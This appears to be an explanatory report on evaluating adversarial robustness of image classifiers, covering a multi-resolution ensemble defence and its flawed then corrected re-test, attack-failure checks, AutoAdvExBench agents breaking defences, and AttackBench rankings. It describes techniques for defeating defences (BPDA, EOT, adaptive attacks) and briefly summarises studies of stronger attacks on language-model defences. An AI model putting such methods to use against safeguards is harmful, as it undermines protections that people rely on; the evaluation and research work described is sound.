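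A fairer comparison would be with worst-loss training in ℓ2. Croce, Rauber and Hein trained such an MNIST network by adapting Mądry and colleagues' code, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 2. It kept 83.4% accuracy at a budget of 1.5 under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 25.8% for the ℓ∞ network of the same architecture, so changing the training norm added about 58 points.

The DDN-trained network's 87.2% is still about four points higher, and at a budget of 2 it leads 74.8% to 67.2%. But its training cap was larger (2.4), and it had four convolutional layers while the other network had two. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks become more robust under the same training, so the architecture could account for some or all of the difference. The two networks also faced different attacks.

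The training norm matters less in some settings. Croce, Rauber and Hein also trained small CIFAR-10 networks, one with an ℓ2 budget of 80/255 and one with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the lowest accuracies they found were 47.8% for the ℓ2-trained network and 48.4% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

For the larger CIFAR-10 networks, the best available comparison is Croce and Hein's re-test of five models built for ℓ2 robustness, at a budget of 0.5:

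| Network by | No attack | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 91.08 | 73.27 | 72.91 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 90.83 | 70.11 | 69.24 |
| Rice and colleagues | 88.67 | 71.60 | 67.68 |
| Rony and colleagues | 89.05 | 67.60 | 66.44 |
| Ding and colleagues | 88.02 | 66.18 | 66.09 |

Engstrom and colleagues' network beat the DDN-trained one by 2.8 points under attack and by 1.8 points on unaltered images. Its architecture is different, so this result does not show which training method is better either. To find out, a researcher would have to train the same architecture with both methods, in the same norm and with the same amount of computation, and then attack both networks with AutoAttack and at least one attack that starts from a misclassified image.

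## A defence that passed the standard test and failed a tailored one

AutoAttack runs the same attacks with the same settings on every network. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works, as Athalye and colleagues did for the ICLR 2018 defences. The two kinds of test gave very different results for a defence published in 2024, and the dispute that followed showed that a tailored test can itself contain errors.

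### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make image classifiers robust without adversarial training. Their network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4. They scale the smaller copies back up and stack all four into an input with 12 channels instead of three. They also add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour. They drew inspiration from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which they suspect make vision more robust.

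Fort and Lakshminarayanan also use the network's inner layers. They found that an attack on the final output has little effect on the earlier layers. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, a simple classifier trained on the middle layers usually still gives "dog". They therefore train one such classifier, or predictor, on each layer and combine the outputs.

Averaging the logits would let a single fooled layer with a huge score outvote all the others. Their rule, CrossMax, prevents this in three steps:

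1. It subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all of that predictor's logits.
2. For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any predictor gives that class.
3. It takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network, and picks the class with the highest result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best model without adversarial training combined three separately trained networks. Under this attack, it kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on the harder CIFAR-100, while the leaders on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%. They also found that when an attack on their models pushed an image towards a class, the image began to look like that class to people.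 They hypothesise that a model with this property is also robust.

Some of their own results gave reason for doubt. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so their standard error is about four points. The published accuracies are also higher than those listed for the attacks that make up the test. On CIFAR-100, the best model without adversarial training had 37.32% accuracy under the second attack but 42.67% on the leaderboard. The leaderboard figure is probably higher because the finished adversarial images were passed through the randomised network again, and some no longer fooled it.

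The gains from combining networks were suspicious too. Three snapshots from the last three passes of a single training run scored 67.97% together on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.44% for the network alone. Such similar networks should share most of their adversarial examples, so much of the gain probably came from the voting rule making those examples harder to find.

### Why the gradients misled AutoAttack

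A small case with three predictors and two classes shows how CrossMax can mislead a gradient:

| Predictor | Logits (dog, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 0, −4 | 0, −2 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| C | 5, 2 | 0, −3 | 0, −1 |
| Median | | | 0, −1 |

The classifier picks "dog", by 0 to −1. The final score for "car" is C's −3 minus B's −2, so raising it pushes C towards "car" and B away from it, even though B is the predictor closest to being fooled. Predictor A contributes no gradient. The score for "dog" stays at 0 as long as at least two predictors prefer that class, so its gradient is zero. After a step or two, a different predictor may have the median score, and the gradient then changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect, which they compare to a game of cat and mouse.

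The random noise, shifts and colour changes add to the problem because they give a different gradient on every pass. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, November 2024) re-tested the defence and attributed its reported robustness to gradient masking from both the randomness and the voting.

Randomness alone does not explain AutoAttack's failure. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found AutoAttack very effective against some randomised ensembles. It also describes strong gradient masking in networks that are differentiable throughout, so a defence can mislead an attack without a non-differentiable step like JPEG compression.

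### The tailored attack and the reply

Both faults already had standard remedies, EOT for the randomness and BPDA for steps that are hard to differentiate, such as the voting rule. Using adaptive techniques of this kind, Zhang's group lowered the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Those are the corrected figures. The first version of the re-test wrongly reported accuracy near zero, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the budget of 8 brightness levels relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation could therefore grow to 160 levels. Fort measured perturbations of about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 30.5 after four. Zhang confirmed the mistake in December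 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly. Measuring the finished perturbation against the original image would have exposed the error.

Fort also argues that the defence keeps real robustness. The re-test used a demonstration model from a public notebook, which may be why it started from 62% on CIFAR-10 instead of 72%. Fort attacked a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 14%, because the models and attacks differ. Fort's figure is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, and if it is just above 20%, it is still far below both the 48% first reported and the leaderboard's 42.67%.

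Fort also questions whether every successful attack within 8/255 should count as a model error, because some change what a person sees. He showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong class as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. Two images with a restricted choice of answers are little evidence of how often this happens. If it is common, the budget is too large for such small pictures, and other networks' scores at that budget are also affected.

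### Telling a failed attack from a successful defence

When an attack fails, an evaluator needs to know whether the classifier resisted it or the search broke down. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, sort the ways that a gradient-based search can break down into six types, with an automatic check for each:

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one on the backward pass (BPDA) |
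| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random versions or nearby points (EOT) |
| Implementation error | The last point of the search does not fool the classifier, but an earlier one does | Return the best point found |
| Non-converging attack | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
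| Non-adaptive attack | The example fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss |

For the fourth check, suppose the attack minimises a loss that falls from 2.0 to 0.5, with 0.03 of the fall in the last ten steps. That is 2% of the total fall, so the check flags the attack as having stopped too early. The implementation error was common when Pintor and colleagues looked for it. The PGD programs in four widely used Python libraries all returned the last point, even if the search had passed through an adversarial example earlier.

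The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator first looks for shattered and stochastic gradients on about ten images, because either fault would make a full run useless. The attack then runs on all the images, and the next three checks use the record of that run. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack last.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences, with 100 test images each. Defensive distillation makes a network so confident that its gradients vanish, and k-winners-take-all is Xiao and colleagues' network that keeps only the strongest activations. Ensemble diversity combines several networks. The two detectors reject images that look adversarial. The table gives accuracy in percent, including the results of two APGD attacks with no repairs:

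| Defence | Failures in the original test | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Shattered gradients, unreachable misclassification | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | Stochastic gradients, implementation error, non-convergence | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
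| Ensemble diversity | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | Shattered gradients, non-adaptive attack | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Non-convergence, unreachable misclassification | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The better of the two APGD attacks came within three points of the repaired test on four defences, so an automatic attack would have been enough to refute those. On the other three, which involve randomness, a very uneven loss surface or a step without a derivative, the attack overstated accuracy by 12 to 50 points. Which loss worked better depended on the defence. DLR broke defensive distillation completely, while cross-entropy left its accuracy at 99%, but cross-entropy was much stronger on the detector by Yu and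 colleagues.

The checks correctly raised no alarm on an undefended network (0% accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%). However, Pintor and colleagues chose the seven defences partly because earlier work had already found faults in the tests of most of them. The results therefore show that the checks catch known faults, but are weaker evidence that they would catch undiscovered ones. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when the checks raise no alarm.

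False alarms are possible too. On six newer defended models, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. One of these models kept 90% accuracy, and the attack failed on all ten of its images, which is a serious warning. For the other five, the failures show that the search can get stuck, but not that the accuracy measured at 8/255 is far too high. Later attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks by a fraction of a percentage point.

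Two of the remedies, changing the loss and making an attack adaptive, still need a person, since Pintor and colleagues write that neither is easy to automate. For the multi-resolution ensemble, the check for stochastic gradients would probably have detected a problem, but averaging would not have fixed the gradients of the voting rule, so somebody had to read the rule and work out how to get around it.

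### What a tailored test costs

Tailoring an attack takes expertise and time, and the researcher must first get the defence to run. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still did not work after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software, and only 46 papers remained. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defence, so published attacks tend to cover eight to thirteen at once. Many defences probably never face a tailored attack from anyone but their own designers.

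This is a large part of the case for a fixed test such as AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to need no tuning by hand. Fort and Lakshminarayanan chose it because they wanted the strongest available test and results comparable with other work. To keep the comparison fair, they ran the randomised version only at the end and did not adjust their models to it. A fixed test also leaves less to judgement. Pintor and colleagues observe that deciding whether an attack is really adaptive has mostly been subjective.

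Supporters of tailored tests argue that a figure that can be compared across defences is of little use if it is wrong. Carlini and colleagues hold that only robustness against the strongest attack matters for security, whatever method that attack uses. A real attacker can study the defence and has no reason to stop at a standard list of attacks. Pintor and colleagues add that automatic benchmarks mostly apply their attacks without checking whether the search worked. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* also argues for adaptive tests, but concedes that they can have bugs too. The results for the multi-resolution ensemble support tailored tests on accuracy, because even the corrected attack lowered the figures by 34 to 51 points. But they also support the fixed test on reliability, because the first tailored result was wrong by a margin that AutoAttack's users rarely have to worry about.

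### Can AI agents run the tailored tests?

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, a tailored test might take little more effort than a standard one. AutoAdvExBench tests whether they can, using 51 programs from the 46 papers and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial examples within the usual budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. The threshold is demanding, because a defence that falls from 90% to 50% counts as unbroken even if its paper claimed 70% under attack.

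General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four steps, and recorded how many of the 51 real defences the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through at each:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that computation differentiable | 22 |
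| Run a one-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Run a many-step attack (PGD) and break the defence | 11 |

Many failures came from the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures often came from gradient masking. In one case the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right fix.

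Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 6 of the 51 real ones. Each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, which is far less than an expert's time would cost.

Success rates rose within months. In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The models date from mid-2025, so these scores probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

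*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty published ones, and argues that defence papers should include this kind of automated search as a minimum. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences of language models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations but failed more than 90% of the time under stronger attacks.

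## AttackBench: 102 attack implementations under one budget

Fixed and tailored tests both depend on attack programs that somebody else wrote. Researchers often choose an attack because its paper reported that it beat earlier ones, but nearly every new attack's paper reports this. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives three main reasons why such comparisons favour the new attack.

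Each paper uses its own networks, images and measure of success. Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report a success rate at one value of ε, and papers on minimum-norm attacks report a median perturbation. Neither figure can be converted into the other. For example, an attack with a median of 0.4 could have a success rate of 55% or 95% at ε = 0.5.

Researchers also often compare a new attack with reimplementations of older attacks from a public library, and nobody has checked these copies against the original code. A faulty copy can make the new attack look better.

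Finally, the attacks get unequal amounts of computation, even when they run for the same number of steps. One step of DDN or FMN takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Other attacks restart several times or search for good settings as they run, so a "1,000-step" attack can use many times more passes than 1,000 steps of DDN or FMN.

### Nine networks and 2,000 passes

AttackBench runs 20 attacks on the same networks and images with the same limit on computation. Cinà and colleagues collected every version they could find of each attack, from the original code and six public libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust. This gave 102 implementations, of which 6 minimise the ℓ0 norm, 21 the ℓ1 norm, 42 the ℓ2 norm and 33 the ℓ∞ norm.

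Five of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images. One has no defence, one has a certified defence, and two were trained with forms of adversarial training. The fifth is Xiao and colleagues' network, which Cinà and colleagues included to see how the attacks perform when gradients are masked. The other four networks classify ImageNet photographs, and three of them had adversarial training. The attacks ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

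A wrapper around each network counts the forward and backward passes for every image and stops the attack at 2,000, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps. It then returns the best adversarial example found during the run, even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one. Every attack keeps its default settings except Carlini–Wagner, whose usual 10,000 steps for each penalty weight would exceed the limit.

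Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find the smallest perturbation, so AttackBench runs them at ten perturbation budgets per image and divides the 2,000 passes among the runs. The starting budget is 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. The budget doubles after a failure and halves after a success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded. The remaining runs do a binary search between those two budgets.

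For example, suppose an ℓ2 attack succeeds on an image at any budget of 2.7 or more. The search tries budgets of 1, 2 and 4, then 3, 2.5, 2.75, 2.625, 2.6875, 2.719 and 2.703. The last budget is within 0.2% of the true threshold, but each run has only about 200 passes, or 100 steps.

### Robustness curves and the optimality score

For each image, an attack's result is a distance d, the size of the smallest perturbation it found that causes an error. An image that the network already gets wrong has a distance of zero. The robustness curve gives the accuracy that remains at every budget:

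ρ(ε) = share of test images with d > ε

Suppose four images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The accuracy is 75% for budgets below 0.2, 50% from 0.2 to 0.5, 25% from 0.5 to 0.9, and zero from 0.9 on. The area under this curve is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.40, which is also the average of the four distances. A stronger attack finds smaller distances, so its curve falls faster and the area is smaller.

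Areas from different networks are not comparable, since a more accurate or more robust network has a larger area under any attack. Cinà and colleagues therefore compare each attack with a combined best, which takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the combined best reduces accuracy to zero, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area for the combined best. The attack's score on that network, its local optimality, is

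(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area that would remain if the attack never caused an error, so an attack that achieves nothing scores 0. An attack that matches the combined best on every image scores 1. With a clean accuracy of 0.9, an ε₀ of 1, an area of 0.36 for the attack and 0.30 for the combined best, the score is

(0.9 − 0.36) / (0.9 − 0.30) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

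The areas are average distances, so the attack's perturbations are 20% larger than the best ones on average, even though its score is only 10% below the maximum.

The score also depends on the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If one of 10,000 images in this example needed a perturbation of size 3, and the attack found it too, neither area would change noticeably, but the score would rise to (2.7 − 0.36) / (2.7 − 0.30) = 0.975. Two attacks that score above 95% can therefore still differ a good deal in perturbation size.

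An attack's overall score, its global optimality, is the average over the five CIFAR-10 networks or the four ImageNet ones.

### The leading attacks

The table gives the three highest overall scores for each norm, in percent. Targeted APGD targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, and APGD-ℓ1 is adapted to the ℓ1 norm. VFGA is a sparse attack that stops early, and BIM is the basic iterative method from 2016.

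| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD-ℓ1 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD-ℓ1 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

Only σ-zero has a clear lead, scoring more than 12 points above FMN on both datasets. In the other comparisons, the top two attacks are within about two points of each other. No attack reached 100%, so each missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

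The good results for APGD are surprising, because it is a fixed-budget attack and the benchmark measures the smallest perturbation. Adding a simple search over budgets was enough to make it competitive with attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. However, it was slower, taking about two and a half times as long as DDN in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, where the two tied.

The tie hides a large difference between networks:

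| Attack, ℓ2 | Undefended | Certified defence | Calibrated adversarial training | Xiao and colleagues | Adversarial training with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 |

DDN did at least as well as APGD on four of the five networks but trailed it by almost ten points on Xiao and colleagues' network, which has masked gradients. Without that network, DDN would lead by 95.3% to 92.9%. Which ℓ2 attack is better therefore depends on how much weight that network should have.

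ALMA had the highest ℓ2 score of any attack on the network trained with extra data, and was within a tenth of a point of the best on the undefended one. Two poor results reduced its average to 76%, so it is not among the leaders. An attack that is excellent on only some networks can still improve a combination of attacks, even if its average is low.

DDN's score also depends on which of AdvLib's two versions is used. The one labelled "DDN-NQ" probably leaves out the rounding to 8-bit values, since it matches Foolbox's results and needs smaller perturbations. The other version averages about 88.5% on CIFAR-10, which would put it behind FMN, at 90.8%. The gap between the versions is largest on the network with calibrated adversarial training, where the other version scores 82.4% and DDN-NQ scores 98.0%. On that network, the combined best reaches zero accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of only about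 0.12, and rounding can easily erase such small perturbations. The 92.9% score comes from DDN-NQ, so its adversarial examples may stop working when saved as ordinary image files.

### The same attack in different libraries

Different programs for the same attack often had very different scores. The table shows the best and worst versions of four attacks, averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack | Best version | Worst version |
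|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 |
| BIM, ℓ2 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | TorchAttacks, 83.0 | AdvLib, 54.7 |

No library was best for everything. AdvLib has many of the top-ranked implementations but also the weakest ℓ2 version of PGD, and Foolbox has a leading version of DDN but a poor ℓ2 version of FMN.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap for APGD to ART's default of five random starting points, compared with one in the original. If each start takes 200 passes, five starts use 1,000 passes per perturbation budget, so the search reaches the limit of 2,000 after about two budgets and ends before trying smaller ones. ART's version still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, but with perturbations much larger than necessary.

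This is mainly a conflict between ART's default setting and the benchmark's limit on passes. Without that limit, a researcher who runs the ART program at one fixed budget would normally benefit from the extra starts. The two programs may also differ in other ways. The 90.9% score is for APGD-ℓ1, while AdvLib's ordinary APGD, which has a single start, averaged only about 81%.

On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because DDN and BIM also use cross-entropy and scored 98.6% and 97.3% in ℓ2 on the same networks. Confusingly, the paper's table of leaders lists the original and AdvLib versions together as programs with the same or very similar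 results.

The original FAB code and ART's Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, although one pass could give the gradient of their difference. Each step therefore takes three passes instead of two, so the limit allows about 667 steps instead of 1,000.

Some programs did not run properly at all. The paper lists five faults:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes if some of its starting images are not misclassified.
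- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes for ℓ1, because the code has no case for that norm.
- JSMA, an early ℓ0 attack, has no untargeted version in ART.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes for ℓ0 during the projection step.

The fourth is a missing feature, not a coding error. In the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Cinà, Rony and colleagues still count five programming errors but describe only the first, second and fifth.

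The libraries also differ in speed. The search over budgets requires a different budget for each image in a batch, and only AdvLib's fixed-budget attacks support this. For ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, Foolbox's BIM took almost four times as long as AdvLib's APGD with the same number of passes.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to check an attack implementation carefully before using it to test a network. A network that withstands a weak implementation could still be easy to fool. They connect this advice to the EU's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

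### Scores for attacks that fail

The benchmark's scores are least reliable for attack implementations that often fail. TorchAttacks' APGD, run with an ℓ2 norm on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, exactly the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. It should score 0 by the formula, but the paper reports 66.2% for this network. Its average score over the five networks is 63%, well above DeepFool's 40.6%, although DeepFool fooled the networks on nearly every image.

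On Xiao and colleagues' network, the scores clearly rank the two FAB implementations in the wrong order. The original code fooled the network on 93.6% of images but scored 1.4%. The TorchAttacks copy scored 50.0%, although it succeeded only on the 34.6% of images that the network already misclassified.

The areas used for the tables probably leave out some of the failures, which the paper's plots seem to include. VFGA found an adversarial example for only 63.6% of ImageNet images. Its ranking score there is 71.2%, but the scores printed with its four curves average 46.9%, which would put it behind PDPGD, at 53.6%. The other leaders fooled the networks on at least 97.9% of images, so the problem should hardly affect their scores.

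### Normalisation, step size and momentum

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks either divide the gradient by its norm or replace it with the best step of a fixed length, as the sign step does for ℓ∞. Either way, the size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the step, as in DDN. Most top-ranked attacks also shrink their steps during the run, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Most use ordinary gradient descent, and only a few use Adam or momentum.

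That last observation understates the role of momentum, because APGD also uses it. Versions of APGD took 12 of the 40 top-five places across the four norms and two datasets, and ranked first in four of the eight rankings, counting the tie with DDN. An attack without momentum can rank first, as DDN did, but momentum is common among the strongest attacks.

The comparison does not show why the top attacks won, because the attacks differ in many ways at once. Measuring what normalisation contributes would require removing it from an attack and leaving everything else unchanged. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient and DeepFool normalises it, but both rank near the bottom. ALMA uses the unnormalised gradient and had some of the best ℓ2 scores on individual networks, though its optimiser rescales the gradient by a running average of its size, which may provide much of the same benefit.

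Some direct evidence for normalisation comes from the σ-zero paper, in which Cinà and colleagues removed the attack's components one at a time, including its gradient normalisation, and concluded that each was essential. This evidence covers only one attack and one norm. The closest equivalent for momentum is Croce and Hein's test of PGD with and without it, where it helped only a little. These results suggest that normalisation matters more than momentum in a white-box search, but no study in this group varied both in the same attack.

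The leading attacks also scored close together, which limits how much any single feature can matter. In ℓ∞, BIM, which has a fixed step size and no momentum, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet, three points and about one point below targeted APGD. Once an attack takes sign steps and searches over budgets, the remaining refinements add little on most networks.

### Limits of the ranking

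Members of the AttackBench team created several of the attacks it ranks. Jérôme Rony created DDN and ALMA and maintains AdvLib with Ismail Ben Ayed, who is also on the team. Maura Pintor led the work on FMN, and Antonio Cinà led the work on σ-zero. Attacks by team members lead the rankings in ℓ0 and ℓ2, while APGD and PDPGD, from other groups, lead in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The team ran every program unmodified apart from the Carlini–Wagner setting and released the benchmark's code, so others can check the results. The choice of networks, default settings and limit on passes could still unintentionally favour some attacks.

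The combined best covers only the attacks that the team ran, so adding a stronger attack would lower the scores of all the others. Even an attack that scores 99% may be far from the true smallest perturbation. The clearest case is Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack beats APGD. AttackBench leaves out Square Attack because it includes only gradient-based attacks. APGD scores 92.8% on that network because it beat most other gradient-based attacks, and this score is weak evidence of how robust the network is.

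The ImageNet comparison group was also small, because Cinà and colleagues saved computation by leaving out programs that had done badly on CIFAR-10. This cut the ℓ2 group from 42 programs to nine. The paper names three versions of DDN, two of FMN, two of APGD, one of targeted APGD and one of BIM. ALMA is not among them, although it had clearly beaten DDN on ImageNet in Rony and colleagues' own tests. Including it would probably have lowered DDN's 98.6%.

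Default settings make the test easy to repeat and match how most people use a library, but they can understate an attack's strength. Mura and colleagues, for example, improved FMN by tuning it. The limit of 2,000 passes also favours attacks that need many steps. When Cinà and colleagues cut the steps from 1,000 to 100 in the σ-zero paper, the success rates of most competing attacks fell, while σ-zero stayed at 100%. The ranking could therefore be quite different at 200 passes.

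The reported total of 815 experiments does not add up either. Running 102 programs on five CIFAR-10 networks makes 510 runs, and running 35 programs on four ImageNet networks makes 140, for a total of 650. The AAAI version repeats these figures. The missing 165 equals 33 ℓ∞ programs times five networks, and the appendix has extra CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ attacks run on one image at a time. Counting those runs would give exactly 815, but the paper does not state that the total includes them.

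Scionis and colleagues, four of whom are also benchmark authors, kept the score under the name Attack Optimality Index. They criticised the original benchmark for evaluating each attack alone rather than in combination with others, and for giving every attack the same number of passes, even those that stop improving early.

They then applied the same idea to defences. If network A keeps 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and 10% at 1, while network B keeps 60% and 40%, A looks better when tested at 0.5 and B when tested at 1. Their Defense Optimality Index measures how far a network's accuracy curve falls, over the whole range of budgets, below the highest accuracy that any tested network reaches at each budget, so networks can be ranked without choosing a single budget. In their ImageNet tests with ℓ∞ perturbations, changing the budget moved each of the ten networks by at least two places in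 AutoAttack's ranking.

The rankings can also change as attacks are added to the leaderboard that Cinà, Rony, Pintor and their co-authors maintain on the project's website. Each time, the program updates the combined best and recalculates every score from stored results, without rerunning the older attacks. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, turns the benchmark into a Python package that researchers can run on their own networks. Its list of supported attacks includes DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDPGD and APGD, but not σ-zero, the leader in ℓ0.
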